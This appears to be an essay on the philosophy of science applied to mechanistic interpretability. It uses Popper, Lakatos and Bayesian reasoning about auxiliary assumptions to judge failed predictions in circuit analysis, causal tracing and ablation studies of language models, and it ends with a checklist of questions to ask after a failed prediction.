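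In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1934) held that scientists test theories by deducing predictions from them. In the lecture slides *Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses*, Maher explains why this leaves Popper with Duhem's problem. A failed prediction refutes the theory only if the auxiliary assumptions are true, and scientists could establish that only by induction, which Popper rejected. Popper therefore proposed the methodological rule that scientists may introduce an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. Maher notes that scientists following this rule may "falsify" a true theory if an auxiliary assumption is false but nobody has found a testable replacement.

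Lakatos (1970), in an essay excerpted as *Science as Successful Prediction*, judged a series of changes to a theory instead of a single test. Scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims by changing the assumptions around it. He called these changes progressive if they predict new facts and at least some of those predictions succeed.

In the 19th century, astronomers twice kept Newton's theory after a failed prediction by proposing an unknown planet. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, they calculated where a planet pulling on it should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but never found it. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the discrepancy. The two proposals had the same form, and only the search for the planets showed which one was right.

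However, Lakatos's standard doesn't determine when to stop defending a hard core. Mayo (1996) points out in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that Lakatos conceded scientists can defend any hard core "progressively."

It helps to test the assumptions separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that a follower of Popper can do this too, by measuring how well each assumption has survived its own tests. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that auxiliary hypotheses are tools that scientists should judge by their reliability, not premises that have to be true. This view suits ablation because the assumption that mean ablation removes the information about Mary and changes nothing else is probably never true. Researchers who treated it as a premise could therefore excuse every failed prediction. But mean ablation may still be reliable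 enough for a given purpose, and researchers can estimate its error rate on networks with known circuits.

### How the blame divides

Bayesians give the hypothesis and the assumption probabilities and calculate how a failure changes both. Let H be a circuit hypothesis and A an assumption that the experiment needs. In an invented example, H has a probability of 0.70 before the experiment, independently of A. The prediction fails with probability 0.05 if H and A are both true, 0.9 if A is true and H is false, and 0.5 if A is false. Then

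P(failure | H) = 0.05 × P(A) + 0.5 × (1 − P(A))

P(failure | not H) = 0.9 × P(A) + 0.5 × (1 − P(A))

P(H | failure) = 0.70 × P(failure | H) / [0.70 × P(failure | H) + 0.30 × P(failure | not H)]

| | A not checked | A checked beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A before the experiment | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Chance of failure if H is true | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Chance of failure if H is false | 0.74 | 0.88 |
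| Probability of H after the failure | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Probability of A after the failure | 0.48 | 0.92 |

The same failure leaves H doubtful if nobody checked A beforehand, but probably false if somebody did. The exact value of 0.5 matters less. If a false A made failure 90 percent likely, as strong self-repair might, the probability of H would fall to 0.50 without the check and to 0.19 with it.

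A researcher who didn't check A beforehand can do so afterwards. Suppose a separate test detects a false A nine times in ten and wrongly flags a true A one time in ten. The probability of H rises from 0.42 to 0.65 if the test indicates that A is false, and falls to 0.18 if it indicates that A is true. Even proof that A is false would only return the probability to 0.70, because it would cancel the evidence against H without adding any evidence for it.

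In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), the philosopher Jon Dorling applies this reasoning to an apparent speeding-up of the moon. Newton's theory could not fully explain it after John Couch Adams corrected an error in Laplace's calculation. Dorling gives Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9, and gives 0.6 to the assumption that other influences, such as tidal friction, were too small to matter. He estimates that only about 2 percent of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by their probability, could have explained the result. The failed prediction then lowers the theory's probability only to 0.897, while the assumption's falls to about 0.003. With the starting probabilities reversed, the theory's falls from 0.6 to 0.56 and the assumption's from 0.9 to 0.07.

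The failure counts mostly against the assumption in both versions because most rival theories explained the moon's motion as poorly as Newton's did. The same happens in the circuit example if failure is also unlikely when H is false. If the 0.9 becomes 0.1, a failure lowers the probability of H only to 0.59, even when A starts at 0.95, and lowers the probability of A to 0.71.

When a circuit hypothesis makes a failed prediction, a rival hypothesis has usually predicted the observed result. The obvious alternative to "this head does the task" is that the head has little to do with it, so ablating it should have little effect. Dorling's contrasting case is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Most rival theories expected the rise that occurred, so the failure damages Marx's theory even if its defenders also blame other assumptions.

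Michael Strevens proposed a simpler calculation in 2001. It assumes that a failure affects H only by showing that H and A are not both true. If H and A start out independent, this gives

P(H after failure) = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

In the circuit example, the result is 0.48 without the check and 0.10 with it, compared with 0.42 and 0.16 in the full calculation. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's assumption is much stronger than it looks. In this example, the assumption leaves out that a false H with a true A makes failure especially likely, which is why the full calculation gives a lower figure without the check. It also leaves out that the prediction sometimes fails even when H and A are both true, which is the main reason the full calculation gives a higher figure with the check.

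A more general objection is that someone who already knows which theory scientists kept can choose probabilities that justify keeping it. Hartmann (2024) recalls that Mayo called Dorling's approach "Dorling's Homework Problem", and doubts that it would have impressed Lakatos, although Hartmann considers Bayesianism a progressive programme in methodology. Dorling anticipates the objection and replies that his conclusions hold over a wide range of starting values. That answers the objection for the lunar example, but a researcher defending a new circuit has more freedom to choose the probabilities, because nobody has agreed on them.

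Evidence from other experiments can limit that freedom. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, so the assumption that other components' contributions stay fixed is probably false when a researcher ablates a late head. A small effect from that ablation is weaker evidence against H than it would be if the researcher had held the later components fixed.

The example also treats H and A as independent. If earlier mean ablations were the main evidence for H, a researcher who now decides that mean ablation is unreliable also has to lower the probability of H.

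### When self-repair is an explanation and when it is an excuse

When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, which they attributed to self-repair. Dorling's reasoning supports this explanation. They already knew from path patching that the name movers affected the logits directly. Nearly every hypothesis consistent with that finding would have predicted a large drop when combined with the assumption that the other heads' contributions would stay fixed. The small drop was therefore as unexpected under most rival hypotheses as under the name mover hypothesis.

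The prediction would also have failed if the path-patching result were itself an artefact of the intervention. But the name movers attend to the indirect object, and their weights copy names. Both findings count against this explanation, and neither relies on ablation.

The claim that other heads compensated becomes testable once the researcher names those heads. If the claim is true, they should copy names after the ablation, and their contributions should grow enough to explain why the logit difference fell less than expected. Holding these heads at their original outputs during the ablation should also make the logit difference fall by about as much as the researcher first expected.

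Wang and colleagues confirmed the first of these predictions by repeating the path patching. Gong and colleagues later tested the others. The backups' contributions grew as predicted, but holding them fixed left most of the network's preference for the right name in place, so the backups don't fully explain why the behaviour survived.

Adding the backups to the circuit only partly satisfies Popper's rule. Wang and colleagues specified what the backups do and when they act, which produced new predictions. However, a larger circuit is harder to refute by ablating everything outside it. Mechanistic Validity notes under *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability* that a sufficiently large circuit almost never fails ablation, because the researcher can always add the ablated component back. Rescuing a hypothesis by adding heads without specifying what they do makes it less testable.

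Citing self-repair without testing for it is an excuse, and in the invented example it leaves H at 0.42. Searching until some head responds is not much better, since a network with 144 heads will probably contain a few whose output changes after any large ablation. The researcher should repeat the search after removing other heads whose loss does similar damage. When Gong and colleagues did this, their method no longer picked out the documented backups, which is good evidence that those backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

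### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that MLP layers in the middle of GPT models store facts, then changed facts by editing the weights of one such layer. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, it seems that it should also show which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this prediction.

Working mainly with GPT-J, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect at each layer with how well an edit to that layer changed the fact. The tracing effects did not usefully indicate which layer would be best to edit. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing effects were related to success for only one kind, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings. That task closely resembles causal tracing, and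 even there the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing effect did.

This does not show that the tracing measurements were wrong, since restoring the middle layers may still recover the answer just as Meng and colleagues reported. The prediction about editing needed two further claims:

- The layers with the largest tracing effects store the fact.
- The best layer to edit is the one that stores the fact.

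At least one of these is false, and there are independent reasons to doubt the claim about editing. An edit to one MLP layer changes the residual stream that all later layers read, so it could override a fact stored elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention very similar to an edit can work through a dormant pathway. In the invented example, if the claim about editing starts with a probability of 0.20, the failed prediction lowers the probability of the storage claim only from 0.70 to 0.62.

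But a defender of the storage claim can't reject the claim about editing only when it is inconvenient. Meng and colleagues treated their successful edits as evidence that the middle layers store facts. If edits can succeed in layers that don't store the fact, the successful edits lose most of their value as evidence. The storage claim then has to depend on other methods, such as blocking attention, and on the tracing itself, which relies on noise and wide windows in ways that are open to doubt.

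The practical claim that causal tracing shows which layer to edit fared much worse. Hase and colleagues tested it directly, so no assumption about where the model stores facts can explain away the failed prediction. A defender could still question their editing methods or their measure of editing success, but would have to show that tracing predicts the best layer under a better method or measure.

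### Passing one ablation and failing another

The hand-built IOI circuit was much more faithful under mean ablation than under resampling. The resampling result doesn't contradict the narrow hypothesis that the circuit keeps most of the behaviour when everything outside it is replaced with means. But both tests are relevant to the broader hypothesis that these heads perform the task, which doesn't specify a replacement value.

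Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that such an experiment supports only the narrow version of the claim. Ablating a circuit shows an effect of the chosen ablation on the chosen prompts, but not that the behaviour could be located only in that circuit. They ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to estimate, the interventions involved and the set of explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. A paper that did this would rarely have to narrow its claim later.

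A narrower claim is less likely to be false, but it also predicts less. By Popper's standard, narrowing a claim is acceptable only if the researcher can explain the difference between the two tests in a way that makes new predictions. For the compiled network that calculates the proportion of "x" characters, the explanation is that only zero ablation destroys the token positions. If so, the circuit should work under zero ablation once it includes the connection that carries those positions, and it does.

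The IOI scores don't yet have as clear an explanation. The resampled activations may push the network towards names from other sentences, which would be spoofing. In that case, the circuit's wrong answers should change with the names in those sentences. Alternatively, the means may supply something the task needs and the circuit lacks, such as information about the sentence template. If so, taking the means over a wider range of text should lower the score. A researcher who limits the claim to mean ablation without trying to distinguish these explanations has only described the two results.

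Sometimes the second test matches the hypothesis more closely than the first, as when Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit's connections instead of whole heads. The poor fit they found counts against the list of connections, but much less against the claim that the name movers copy names. Researchers should report which part of a hypothesis each test examined, because one part can be wrong while another is right.

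Repeatedly narrowing a hypothesis is a bad sign. If a researcher adds a restriction after every failed prediction, the hypothesis will eventually cover only the experiments that have already succeeded.

### What a successful prediction is worth

Unchecked assumptions weaken the evidence from successful predictions as well as failed ones. In the invented example, a successful prediction raises the probability of H from 0.70 to 0.87 if the probability of A is 0.60, and to 0.95 if the probability of A is 0.95. A researcher who plans to blame A for a failed prediction should therefore claim less support for H from a successful one.

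How much a successful prediction supports a circuit also depends on how many rival explanations would have passed the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first searched for circuits and found many different ones that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret these circuits and found several ways to match a given circuit's neurons to logic gates.

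They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. A network can compute XOR in more than one way, for example as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both candidates achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each at several places in the network.

The number of circuits is less troubling than the existence of two algorithms. If a small circuit works, some larger circuits that contain it will probably work too, and circuits with different connections can share a mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found in their copying experiments. The two algorithms, however, involve different intermediate calculations. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to tell the algorithms apart. A language model can be tested on many more prompts, but it has far too many possible circuits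 for anybody to check them all. The XOR result shows that passing these tests is not enough to establish an explanation, but it doesn't show how many rivals the IOI circuit has.

Rivals of this kind make a large difference in the invented example. Suppose A is certainly true and H has a probability of 0.70. If the remaining 0.30 belongs to rivals that would pass only one time in ten, a success raises the probability of H to 0.96. If 0.25 belongs to rivals that would pass as often as H, and only 0.05 to rivals that would pass one time in ten, a success raises it to 0.73. Repeating the same test would not help much, because it can't change the relative odds of explanations that predict the same result.

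A better test is one that these rivals might fail. Mechanistic Validity borrows Popper's term "corroboration" for surviving such a test, and uses "confirmation" for support from tests that the hypothesis was built to pass. On this view, a circuit that researchers found by patching and then evaluated by patching has only been confirmed. This is too strict if the later patching makes a risky prediction on new prompts, but the shared assumptions still weaken the evidence.

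Mechanistic Validity gives induction heads as an example of a well-supported claim. The claim links a particular attention pattern to information from an earlier head, to the ability to continue repeated text, and to a sudden change in the loss during training. Researchers can test each link separately, and the tests don't all depend on the same replacement value. The name mover label has some of this support because Wang and colleagues checked what the heads would copy as well as the effect of removing them.

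### What kind of thing a circuit is

Researchers also disagree about failed predictions because they mean different things by "the IOI circuit". On an operational view, which goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, the procedure defines the concept, so the IOI circuit is whatever path patching returns with a given set of prompts and replacement values. On a realist view, the circuit is a structure in the network, and path patching is a fallible way of finding it.

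If two methods return different circuits, a realist concludes that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. Someone with an operational view can say that the methods measured different things. The operational claim is harder to refute but predicts less. It implies that another team will get the same circuit by following the same procedure, but nothing about the result of a different ablation. In the editing case, the experiment by Hase and colleagues cast doubt on the realist claim that "this layer stores the fact." It did not undermine the measured size of the tracing effect, which is an operational result.

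Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the realist view that a network's internal structure contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They also argue that the idealised explanation is unique. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's activations.

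The XOR results are consistent with there being one best explanation that the usual tests fail to single out, but they make it harder to know when anybody has found it. Comparing intermediate steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because the researcher first has to decide how the steps of an algorithm correspond to activations, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough correspondence can match almost any algorithm.

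Joshi and colleagues take a position between the two views. They argue that evidence can identify a class of explanations that the available experiments can't tell apart, without settling which one is real. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. Similarly, two circuit hypotheses may predict the same results under mean ablation but different results under another intervention.

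Méloux and colleagues also consider whether researchers need a unique explanation. An engineer who wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works reliably for that purpose, but someone who wants to know how the model reached an answer needs to rule out competing explanations.

Mechanistic Validity takes a moderate realist view, treating circuits as real and the methods for finding them as fallible. This view suits most published circuit claims, because they go beyond the procedure that produced them. For example, Wang and colleagues described heads that move names, which implies predictions about new prompts, new interventions and the heads' weights. Researchers who prefer the operational view can avoid many disputes by including the procedure in the claim, but they then give up those predictions.

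### What to fix before the experiment

Mechanistic Validity's falsifiability criterion requires researchers to state, before collecting the data, a specific result that would make them give up the claim, with a numerical threshold. "If the circuit doesn't generalize, we would revisit the claim" doesn't meet this criterion because it specifies no test or threshold. Mechanistic Validity also warns against switching measures, such as predicting a result on logit difference but reporting accuracy when the logit difference falls short.

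Suppose a researcher claims that the layer 8 MLP is a main location for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The researcher will run distributed alignment search (DAS) three times and test each resulting direction on 200 new prompts. The claim fails unless DAS beats a random direction by at least 0.10 in interchange intervention accuracy in at least two of the three runs.

This condition is clear, and a similar threshold would have rejected the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the same layer for IOI, which changed very few answers. But that direction had a large effect on logit difference, so an equally low threshold on that measure would probably have accepted it. Choosing the measure in advance therefore matters as much as choosing the threshold.

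But the condition mentions only the hypothesis. DAS could miss a real signal because the search went badly or the signal isn't linear, and it could pass the test by using a dormant pathway. A complete plan would also specify how to check for these errors, for instance by running DAS on a planted signal of known strength and by patching the whole MLP. Otherwise the researcher can still choose which assumption to blame after seeing the result.

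Eftekharizadeh describes a stricter procedure. The study of self-explanations divided its questions into a development set for building the methods, a selection set for fixing choices such as where to intervene, and a test set for one final analysis. Researchers could change a method after it failed on the development set, but they could not replace it after it failed on the test set. If a researcher keeps abandoning methods until one succeeds, the success is weak evidence. The same rule covered the strength of an intervention, which a researcher could otherwise keep raising until the text changed.

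Eftekharizadeh found that one result met the criterion, but that the interventions had changed the activations by unequal amounts. Eftekharizadeh reported both facts and did not change the criterion.

Eftekharizadeh also holds that a failed control supports only the conclusion "not established", because the model might use the information through a pathway that the experiment didn't test. This is right if the claim is only that some such pathway exists, but a circuit hypothesis is usually more specific. If it names the heads, the information they carry and the size of the expected effect, a failure with well-checked assumptions is evidence that it is false. A researcher who concludes only "not established" after such a failure has replaced the circuit hypothesis with the weaker claim that some circuit exists.

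Exploratory work can't meet these standards from the start, because nobody can state a threshold for heads they haven't found yet. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads only after the surprising result. The researcher can then state the revised hypothesis and what would refute it before testing it on new sentence templates or another model.

### Questions to ask after a failed prediction

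The order matters because the early questions are cheap to answer and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What did the researcher commit to before seeing the result? The record should give the hypothesis, prompts, replacement value, units, measure and threshold, along with the planned checks on the assumptions. Without one, the failure may still be informative, but readers should treat any explanation of it as a new hypothesis.
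2. Did the experiment work? Putting a component's own activation back should change nothing, and ablating a component with a known effect should reproduce that effect. The failure should also be larger than the sampling error and appear on more than a few unusual prompts.
3. Does the hypothesis really predict the result that failed to appear? A claim about whole heads may say nothing about individual connections, and a claim about storage may say nothing about editing.
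4. Which false assumptions could have caused an error in this direction? If the behaviour survived, self-repair, a dormant pathway or leftover information could explain it. If the behaviour broke when it should have survived, spoofing and fragility are more likely.
5. How well had anyone checked those assumptions beforehand? If the checks were good, the hypothesis should take most of the blame.
6. What would the rival hypotheses have predicted? If they would also have predicted the opposite result, the fault probably lies in an assumption that they share. If they predicted the failure, the hypothesis is in more trouble.
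7. Can a separate test show that the suspected assumption is false? For self-repair, the researcher can hold the later components fixed. For a harmful replacement value, the researcher can try others, and for fragility, a size-matched null. If the assumption passes, it is no longer a good excuse.
8. Which earlier results relied on the same assumption? If the researcher now rejects it, those results lose support too, including any that favoured the hypothesis.
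9. What new prediction does the repaired hypothesis make, and what result would count against it? The researcher should write both down before testing it on new data. If the repair makes no new prediction, the researcher should report that the original prediction failed and lower the probability of the hypothesis.
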